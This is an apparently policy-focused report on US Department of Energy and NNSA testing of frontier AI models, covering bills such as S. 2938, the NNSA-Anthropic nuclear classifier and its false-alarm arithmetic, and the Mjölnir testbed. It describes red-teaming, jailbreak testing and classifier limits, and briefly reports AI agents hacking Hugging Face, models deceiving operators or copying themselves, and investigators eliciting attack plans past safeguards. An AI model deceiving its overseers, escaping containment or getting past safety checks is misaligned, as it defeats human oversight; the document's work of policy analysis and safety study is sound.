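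A developer who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and fines for breaking the act's rules could reach $1 million a day. A developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the commerce secretary, each of which could take another 90 days. A disputed release could therefore take about nine months to resolve, and rivals may overtake the model before then.

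DOE would have had a supporting role, helping to design the evaluation and the red-teaming standards. DOE and the NNSA would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorised $50 million for the office. Like the April framework, it did not cover loss of control, and it barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

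Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had meanwhile proposed a far larger programme at DOE. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have set up at least eight AI research centres at the national laboratories and had DOE hire and train at least 500 new researchers. As introduced in July, it authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It also required DOE to run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks. These covered more than Romney's list, including not only weapons and malware but also models that deceived their operators or acted on their own against human intentions.

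The bill did not require companies to submit their models, so it did not make DOE a regulator. It also directed DOE to develop "best-in-class" AI models in partnership with industry. DOE would therefore have been promoting AI while assessing its dangers. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, since DOE would not have decided whether its partners could release their products.

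The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) was a separate, more modest bill. It would have provided $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, mostly for research. It would also have had DOE classify the safety risks relevant to its missions and study ways to reduce them. The Manchin bill got through committee in November, but none of these bills became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after Romney's was introduced.

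### What lapsed and what survived

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate.

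The instruction to collect reports from developers lapsed at once, but the Commerce Department could still have sent them a questionnaire. Its power to do so came from the Defense Production Act and from an older executive order that had delegated the president's survey powers to the department.

The October 2024 memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not automatically cancel it. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) lists it as enacted, though that is little evidence of whether agencies kept following it. Trump's review also covered the memorandum, because Biden had issued it to fulfil a section of the revoked order. Officials working for Trump now had to meet the deadlines Biden had set in it.

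The AI Safety Institute and its taskforce, TRAINS, survived. NIST reports that by May 2026 TRAINS had members from more than ten agencies. Much of the voluntary part of Biden's arrangement therefore outlasted the mandatory part. The institute belonged to an agency with its own legal basis and budget, and its agreements with developers did not need a presidential order to remain in effect. A new administration could also use the institute's testers for new purposes.

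But the institute continued only because the new officials wanted it to, which is a weak position for a body that may have to report that an important company's model is dangerous. Under the Romney bill, the president could have left the top post empty but could not have cancelled developers' legal duty to run the evaluation and submit the results.

DOE no longer had to build the tests for biology, chemistry and infrastructure that the order had required. It kept its laboratories, supercomputers and legal responsibility for nuclear secrets because these all rested on acts of Congress. Its scientists could still test any model that a developer agreed to bring them.

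## What the Energy Department's laboratories can test

The case for using DOE's scientists is strongest on nuclear weapons, because AI company staff without a clearance cannot lawfully see Restricted Data. An engineer who checks a model's answer against textbooks therefore cannot tell whether it is a harmless mistake or a secret.

Companies already test their models' nuclear knowledge using public material. OpenAI had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects question a version of its reasoning model o1 that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on topics such as enrichment and the theft of nuclear material, and another 87 that needed expert or hands-on knowledge. On the larger set, the finished o1 beat the company's earlier model GPT-4o by 20%. This means o1 knew more nuclear engineering than GPT-4o, but questions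 written without access to secret information can't be used to determine whether it knew enough to help a weapons programme.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes the same obstacle. The forum, an industry body for the largest developers, held workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. They found that a company without realistic threat information struggles to design a good test or decide what score should concern it. The forum avoided this problem by leaving out weapons design and studying the security of civilian plants and materials.

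Its experts also gave a reason to think that testing models for nuclear risks matters less than it seems. A terrorist's main difficulty is getting weapons-usable material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Better guards and locks might therefore reduce the danger more than changes to the model. This argument is persuasive for a small group with no material, but much less so for a government that has enriched uranium and lacks weapon designers. The experts also worried that a model could help someone steal material by piecing together a site's layout from scattered public documents or writing messages that fool the staff. Still, they thought dangerous knowledge was harder to single out in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. AI may add comparatively little danger in the nuclear field, where government scientists have their greatest advantage over companies.

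Many useful tests require no secret information. In November 2026, for example, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four. Testers need a classified laboratory mainly when a dangerous-looking answer might be wrong and only someone with secret knowledge can tell whether it is.

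### Inside a classified evaluation

The laboratory first needs secure access to the model, as the White House asked in October 2024. The company might copy the model's parameters onto a government machine, or run the model in a cloud service that the government has approved for classified information. Either way, the company risks its most valuable property, the parameters, and the laboratory risks exposing questions that could show a foreign weapons designer which problems American experts consider hard.

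Next, cleared specialists write the questions. They can sensibly start with the steps needed to build a weapon, concentrating on those where programmes tend to get stuck. For each step, they need questions whose answers they can check against secret documents. In an automated test, a computer puts the same questions to every new model, so staff can compare it with earlier ones. In human red-teaming, a specialist talks to the model, disguises the purpose of a request and follows up on partial answers. The automated test is faster and easier to repeat, but it finds only what the specialists thought to ask about.

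These tests are harder to score than those in some other fields. Britain's AI Security Institute can score a hacking test by checking whether the model broke into a simulated network, but evaluators won't build a bomb to check a model's instructions, so specialists have to judge the answers. Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 50 right, and a diligent student could have found 38 of those answers in a library. The other two are the important result, and a report giving only the score of 80% would hide them. Mistakes also matter, because a model that explains ten steps correctly and gets the eleventh subtly wrong could delay a weapons programme by months.

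Secrecy limits what the laboratory can tell the company after a test. If it reports that the model answered a particular question correctly, it confirms secret information to everyone who reads the report. It can instead say that the model gave worrying help in some general area, or provide a list of warning signs that is safe to share. A developer could therefore learn that its model had a problem without learning enough to fix it or to argue that the testers were mistaken.

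### The tests of Claude

The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Amazon's cloud business helped Anthropic prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was due to last until February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

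Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models were or how good the tests were. Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale when the tests began, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for months when Anthropic announced the pilot. The pilot showed that government specialists could examine a commercial model under secure conditions, but not that they could do so in 30 days, before the model's public release.

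After a year of red-teaming, the two sides built a classifier that Anthropic could use every day. The classifier, which Anthropic described in August 2025, is an AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels those about nuclear topics as worrying or harmless.

The NNSA first wrote a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into the classifier. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. The NNSA supplied some samples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the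 prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

### What the classifier would do with a million conversations

Those three percentages are enough to work out roughly what was in the test set. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed. If *d* is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then:

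(1 − 0.948) × *d* = 1 − 0.962

*d* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 220 of the 300 test prompts were dangerous and about 80 were harmless. Real conversations are almost all harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters much more in practice than it did in the test, and 80 prompts are too few to measure it well. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. Even a result with no false alarms would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3.7%.

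If 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, the classifier flags about 95 of those 100. Its false-alarm rate determines how many of the other 999,900 it also flags.

| False-alarm rate | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test result) | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
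| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, ten out of every eleven flags are false. If the company banned every flagged user, most of those banned would be students, engineers and people following the news.

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole, because most people ask about subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, which a nuclear classifier should rarely flag. But when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the events. Anthropic then used a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. If a second stage like this dismissed 99 out of every 100 false flags, the 1,000 in the table would fall to 10, and a person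 could read the conversations that were still flagged. Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate for real conversations, so we don't know how close the system comes to that.

The most useful evidence from outside the test came from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who sent Claude deliberately dangerous prompts as part of their routine work without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged those prompts. They were a fairer trial than the prompts generated from the NNSA's samples, although Anthropic does not report how many there were. The company was applying the classifier to only part of Claude's traffic at the time, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported.

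Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to block. This assumes that a model can reveal only what it has read. The first weapons designers worked out their secrets from physics, and a model that reasons well might reconstruct some of them from public sources. The White House raised a similar concern in 2024, when it told agencies that AI could already extract hidden information from redacted data. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer if it is about evidence, because the public cannot know whether Claude could have revealed anything dangerous while the NNSA's findings stay secret.

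Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. This arrangement uses government knowledge efficiently, since the NNSA can prepare one list of indicators for many companies to apply. But the list becomes less useful as it goes out of date, so the NNSA has to keep testing new models to find out what belongs on it.

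### Supercomputers and the people who use them

The laboratories have also run companies' models on classified computers. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on a classified network. This followed an agreement that January to make the models available to about 15,000 laboratory scientists (Engadget, *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*). Under the agreement, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety.

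Scientists use the model on Venado for research rather than safety testing. But installing it taught Los Alamos how to load a commercial model onto a classified machine and keep it working, which solves some of the practical problems of running a safety test. Weapons scientists who use a model every day will also notice when it gives correct information that it shouldn't have. A testing programme would have to assign someone to collect those observations.

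DOE's newest large computer for AI is Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), dated 24 November, lists it among the first-year results of the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. DOE also reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from its partners. Some of those partners make the models that DOE might have to judge.

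Putting a few thousand questions to a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so DOE needs less for most evaluations than such figures might suggest. A supercomputer becomes useful when testers want to fine-tune a large model or let it work for days on a long task with many attempts. The weapons laboratories also use their machines to simulate how warheads behave. In principle, they could check a warhead design proposed by a model in the same way, which no company could do. For most tests, the scarce resource is the time of people who can write the questions and judge the answers.

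Horizon credits the three weapons laboratories with deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Horizon also says that in mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios mentioned DOE, the military and the intelligence agencies as possible homes for CBRN testing.

For chemistry and biology, however, the government was still planning its secret tests when Biden left office, and the deadlines for the roadmap and DOE's pilot project fell in May and July 2025. Those plans are weaker evidence of what the laboratories can do than the tests of Claude, because a company has described the results of the Claude tests.

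### Mjölnir, a testbed for the electricity grid

In April 2026, DOE opened Mjölnir, a testbed for evaluating AI models for energy operations. Lawrence Livermore built it with the DOE office responsible for the cybersecurity of the energy supply. Utilities, grid operators, suppliers and researchers can upload a model and attack it to find its weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

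A grid operator, for example, might use AI to forecast the next day's demand for electricity. An attacker who could slightly alter the weather data used in the forecast might make it wrong enough to leave the operator short of power. On the Mjölnir testbed, the operator could run the same attack on two candidate models and compare how well they held up. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the platform measures how likely a model is to behave unsafely, reveal sensitive data or deteriorate when part of the system fails.

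This is valuable for a utility that is about to connect AI to its control room. It would do little to stop someone using a chatbot to plan an attack on that utility, because Mjölnir measures how vulnerable a model is to attackers, not how much it could help them. Frontier developers may also hesitate to use it. Edwards lists AI developers among the intended users, but uploading a frontier model would mean handing over closely guarded parameters, which isn't a concern for a utility choosing a small forecasting model.

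### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, the companion to that week's executive order. Section 3(f) rescinded and replaced the October 2024 memorandum, withdrawing its instruction for the NNSA to lead testing of frontier models for nuclear risks, along with the 30-day target and the yearly report on the results.

The published text of NSPM-11 does not restore any of them. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and it may cover testing models for nuclear risks. The NNSA can keep testing any model that a company volunteers. But there is no longer a known presidential order that would stop an official from ending the programme to save money.

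The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page on national security, describes the NNSA as the leader of nuclear safety testing for the whole government. Its wording closely follows the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a statement from the day after Biden signed the old memorandum, so the page is weak evidence for who has the role now.

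Most of DOE's new tasks concern the government's own use of AI.

- Secure computing. The president's science adviser and budget director had until 3 September to write a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power, with DOE among the agencies they had to work with. The plan was supposed to include high-security sites for AI and an AI "test range".
- Help for companies. By 3 October, DOE, the Department of War, the NSA and the head of national intelligence were to form partnerships with willing developers. They could share intelligence, hold joint red-team exercises, help to vet staff and strengthen security at data centres. One aim is to prevent distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.
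- Shared models and data. The same four had until 3 October to start exchanges through which national security agencies could use one another's models and data.
- New applications. DOE has to develop uses of AI for national security through the Genesis Mission. This task has no deadline.

The White House described the test range as being for "national security use cases", meaning that testers would check whether an AI system works well enough for a soldier or an intelligence analyst to rely on. If the system looks for tanks in satellite pictures, for example, they might show it tanks under camouflage. Testing whether a member of the public could use a chatbot to make nerve gas is a separate job, although testers could use the same secure computers for both.

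Trump also ordered the NSA and the intelligence director to develop standard methods for testing AI in national security. He did not assign DOE a role, although it has the longest published record of classified testing of frontier AI.

The president's memorandum ordered only a plan for high-security computing facilities, though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to their "buildout." The test range depends on money from Congress. DOE opened Mjölnir and Lux in 2026, but neither is the test range or a high-security site of the kind the memorandum describes. Mjölnir opened two months before the memorandum, and Lux belongs to the Genesis Mission and is at Oak Ridge, a science laboratory outside the NNSA.

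### What the laboratories lack

A weapons physicist can recognise a dangerous answer, but may not know how to get one from a model trained to refuse, or how to tell whether the model has detected that it is being tested. People with those skills can usually earn far more at an AI company. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff, and ordered the creation of a reserve of outside experts the government could call on. Both measures suggest that agencies are short of such people.

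The NNSA would also have trouble estimating how many people it needs. GAO reviewed the NNSA's long-term plan for the science and engineering behind the nuclear stockpile and found that it had not fully assessed what it would need to spend on the workforce and research programmes. Officials said they had concentrated on buildings because of a deadline. In August 2026 the NNSA told GAO that by the end of the year it would develop a process for updating the plan regularly. The audit was about warheads, but an agency that has not fully costed its main scientific workforce is poorly placed to estimate how much of that workforce a new testing mission would need.

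DOE's inspector general has found weaknesses in how the department manages its own technology. According to MeriTalk, a review published on 22 December 2025 concluded that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity and needed clearer lines of authority. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) also found that the NNSA had set no performance indicators for a software project for safety analysis and forecasting, and no criteria for deciding whether the finished product met its users' needs.

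These findings concern DOE's internal management, so they are not direct evidence of the quality of the tests on Claude. They are relevant to a larger programme because an automated evaluation is also software, and someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result. Without an agreed threshold, officials could interpret the scores however they liked.

Dividing the work among contractors makes consistent testing harder. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models, Livermore built Mjölnir and Oak Ridge has Lux. The government therefore has several teams with different strengths, and two of them could check each other's results. But if each team writes its own questions and sets its own thresholds, a model might look dangerous at one laboratory and acceptable at another. Federal officials at the NNSA would have to impose a common method, and they would need enough expertise to choose a good one.

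Bringing models into weapons laboratories creates its own security risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the networks holding weapons secrets are cut off from the internet, but much of the related research and preparation happens on less protected systems. As sensitive data moves between more organisations, spies have more places to look for it. An evaluation puts a company's model parameters and the government's nuclear questions in the same facility, so a single break-in could expose both. Testing fewer models, on machines used only for that purpose, would reduce the risk but slow the programme.

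The most basic gap is legal. Like CAISI, DOE depends on developers' consent and cannot delay a release.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy want to close part of this gap. Their *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the House received on 27 July, would have the NNSA run a seven-year programme of nuclear evaluations. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the programme would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to give the laboratories secure access and the technical information needed for a meaningful test. Testers would look for sensitive nuclear information and check whether a model could get around its safeguards or behave deceptively.

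Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating risks to nuclear secrets, and the bill would turn that work into a formal programme. DOE would have to report to Congress every year on the trends and risks it found. The sponsors' summary does not mention any power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

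## The 2025 bill to make the Energy Department test models before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require all frontier model developers to take part in a DOE testing programme. At the time, the Trump administration was still deciding what role the Commerce Department's own testers should have.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI that June, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". His department told the centre to look for back doors in rival countries' AI systems and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies.

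The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted to narrow the centre's work. On 24 July, he said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He thought NIST should go back to measurement science and work out what makes a good evaluation, so that companies could run their own.

Six days later, Kratsios said the government needed the right experts "at places like the Department of Energy", the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He added that the national laboratories already employed people who could run such tests. But he did not want these risks to drive AI policy, and he did not suggest giving DOE power over developers.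 Two months later, the senators also chose DOE, but their bill would make testing mandatory.

### What developers would have to do

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or S. 2938, applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It sets no minimum revenue, so a ten-person start-up that downloaded a very large open model and substantially retrained it would have the same duties as OpenAI.

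The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, DOE could not lower the threshold by itself.

Developers would have to participate in the programme and, on request, give DOE any materials needed to run it. These could include the model's code, weights and training data, and details of how the developer built it. Biden's order had required only information about models, but S. 2938 would let DOE request the model itself.

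DOE would offer classified tests to estimate how likely it was that each model would cause an "adverse AI incident". The testers would have to try jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as good as those they expected in the real world. Their red teams would need to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, DOE would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders.

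Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks DOE found. DOE would also write containment protocols and contingency plans. If a model tried to copy itself onto other computers during a test, for example, DOE might advise the developer to run it only on machines cut off from the internet. The bill makes these plans recommendations, so the developer could ignore the advice.

The bill's list of adverse incidents includes weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a model to deceive its operators. It also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which weapons scientists have no special ability to measure.

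The bill's definition of a loss of control is too broad to be useful in a test. It includes any case where an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator has set a limit of 100. DOE would need a narrower definition before its test scores meant much. The bill also has no general duty to report real incidents, so DOE would learn about them only if it asked.

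| Time after enactment | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 90 days | DOE sets up the programme |
| 360 days | The energy secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight |
| At least once a year | The secretary updates the plan |
| 7 years | The programme ends unless Congress renews it |

If DOE used the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only 270 more to test models and write a plan based on the results. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose automatic monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing. It would also cover whether oversight needed more money, a new office or a new agency, so DOE could recommend that another body take over the work.

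DOE would also have to propose options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

### Whether DOE could refuse a release

Journalists and supporters described DOE's power over releases differently. The magazine Reason wrote that developers would submit information about their models for "testing and approval". Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. But *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office,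 mentioned only a duty to submit information before deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) read the bill the same way in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

The bill's wording supports Hawley's office. Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying an advanced system unless they are "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires developers only to participate in the programme and supply materials on request. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. If DOE found that a model gave real help with making nerve gas, a developer who had met both duties could still release it. Under the Romney bill of 2024, Commerce could have prohibited the release.

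The bill is less clear about whether a developer would have to wait for DOE to finish its tests. It requires DOE to "offer" testing but doesn't define participation, so DOE might decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are complete. Because the bill sets no time limit for testing, officials could then delay a model's release by working slowly or asking for more material. A developer could argue in court that Congress had given DOE a right to information but no right of approval. It would have a good case, but a company planning to launch the next month might prefer to negotiate.

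The ban also applies to the whole company. Read strictly, it would bar a developer that withheld the training data for an old model from releasing a new one, even if the developer cooperated fully on the new one. This would give DOE considerable leverage over companies that depend on frequent releases.

The bill is weak on internal use. Its ban applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access to a model, so it would not stop a company from running a dangerous model on its own machines. MIRI's commentary criticised the bill for not requiring developers to disclose information before training or internal use. That criticism is correct, since developers would have to supply materials only on request. But a company preparing a training run for a commercial model would already count as a covered developer, so DOE could ask about the model before it existed if officials knew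 the run was coming.

S. 2938 would therefore give DOE the power to obtain a model, which CAISI lacks, but no power to act on a bad result.

### How much the fine would hurt

A company that broke either rule would pay at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum is:

$1 million × 365 = $365 million

Because the amount is the same for every company, it would hurt small developers far more than large ones.

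| Developer's yearly revenue | Minimum fine for a full year, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 73% |
| $5 billion | 7.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.73% |

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million, the minimum daily fine, about every ten and a half minutes. If its new model led the market for 90 days before a rival overtook it, defying DOE that whole time would bring a fine of at least $90 million. Few large companies would openly break a federal law to avoid paperwork, but some might pay that fine to keep their weights private.

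S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the Romney bill, so a large company could face a much bigger penalty. The bill gives no guidance on how far a fine should exceed the minimum, and it does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it. Unlike the Romney bill, it does not include prison sentences.

### Regulation in practice, without new money

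Hawley presented the bill as "common-sense testing and oversight" that would inform Congress and the public. Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market and that a federal body needed to watch for threats. The public might learn less than Hawley suggested, because the tests would be classified, the individual reports would go to the developers, and DOE would not have to publish the yearly plan it sends to Congress.

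In *S 2938 Introduced*, a review on a chemical security blog, Coyle (2025) agreed that the bill would not formally make DOE a regulator. But Coyle argued that a duty to supply information, backed by fines, was regulation in practice and was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The claim that the duty is regulation in practice is persuasive, because a company would have to satisfy DOE's requests before it could sell its product. The prediction is too confident, because DOE would need a new law before it could license or ban models, and the programme would end after seven years if Congress did nothing.

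Coyle also objected that the bill does not limit how DOE may share what it collects, including under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, so a rival could not obtain a model's weights just by requesting them. Sharing within the government is a more realistic worry, because the bill does not bar DOE from giving a model submitted for safety testing to an intelligence agency for some other purpose.

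The bill provides no new funding, whereas the Manchin bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for DOE's AI work. A House draft of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Without extra money, DOE would have to take staff and computing time from its other work. Testing would then probably be slow, which would hurt developers most if DOE made them wait for results.

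### Innovation, stolen weights and staff

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was already warning that regulation could hold back innovation and help China compete. In April 2026, after the same DOE programme appeared in a larger draft bill, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, made a fuller case against the programme in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It called voluntary testing through CAISI a "healthy equilibrium" and saw no reason to build a second testing centre at DOE.

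Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied to the general worry by arguing from the industry's own claims about AI. He said in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that if AI really could supersede human intelligence, Congress had to get serious about oversight. This is a good argument for some federal oversight, but it doesn't show that DOE should provide it. The harm to innovation would depend mostly on how fast DOE worked. A developer would lose little if DOE could examine its model in a week, but the bill doesn't guarantee that.

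The foundation's best argument is that model weights could be stolen from DOE. A file of weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive, and DOE has a poor record of keeping intruders out. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. In 2020, Russian intelligence got into business networks at DOE and the NNSA. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

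These cases don't show that DOE's classified networks are equally easy to enter. In testimony published by the House science committee, Tilden said that the three NNSA laboratories often do classified work and need the highest levels of security, while DOE's science laboratories host thousands of researchers from around the world. Testing at Livermore would therefore be safer than at a laboratory with many visitors, but S. 2938 does not specify where DOE should keep the weights or how well it must protect them.

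Even an excellent government facility would be an unusually attractive target if it held models from several competing companies. DOE could reduce this danger by testing each model on the developer's machines without taking a copy. The bill allows this because DOE may request the weights but is not required to. However, the laboratory would then have to protect its secret test questions on a company's computers.

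DOE would also struggle to find enough testers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, observed that the people who build and stress-test the most capable models are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government. It also noted that the median age of federally employed scientists and engineers is over 45, but that figure is a poor guide to DOE's laboratories, where most scientists work for contractors. The institute suggested housing a specialist team at NIST, which has flexible hiring rules and relatively high pay.

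The laboratories could supply weapons specialists quickly. With 90 days and existing budgets, they would find it harder to assemble a team that could also test for deception, loss of control and damage to the labour market. Outside assessors could fill some of the gaps, but they would need security clearances for the classified work, and DOE would have to pay them.

### The bill and its successors in 2026

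The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee on the day the bill was introduced. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, unless the AI industry's opposition stopped it. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the referral as the latest action.

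Blackburn put the programme into a bill of her own the same week. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had been working on the draft with the White House. The nearly 300-page draft also covers subjects such as copyright and children's safety. Her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes the same DOE programme, with the same duty to supply information and the same ban on deployment without compliance. The draft would also give CAISI a statutory basis. The summary does not assign classified tests to DOE and the rest to CAISI, though that division would be an argument for having both.

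The ATOMIC Act, the bill on testing AI for nuclear risks that Representatives Jacobs and Maloy introduced in July, is a narrower version of the idea, limited to the field where DOE has the most expertise. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it would also protect trade secrets, which would answer part of Coyle's objection.

In September 2026, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on S. 2938. AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and current and former employees of AI companies had begun warning publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. The senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess,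 and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

By then, other lawmakers were backing a regulator in the Commerce Department. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". S. 2938 does not give the energy secretary that power.

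Democrats then won both houses in November, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Blumenthal will be in the majority when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but S. 2938 will expire with the old one, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

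## How the White House handled frontier models in 2026

While S. 2938 was in a Senate committee, the Trump administration held back two companies' models without any new law, imposing export controls on Anthropic and asking OpenAI to delay a launch. A year earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had complained that officials used national security as a pretext for regulating AI.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the administration's approach. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. According to Tom's Hardware, it found thousands of these flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to sell to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their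 software before attackers had similar tools.

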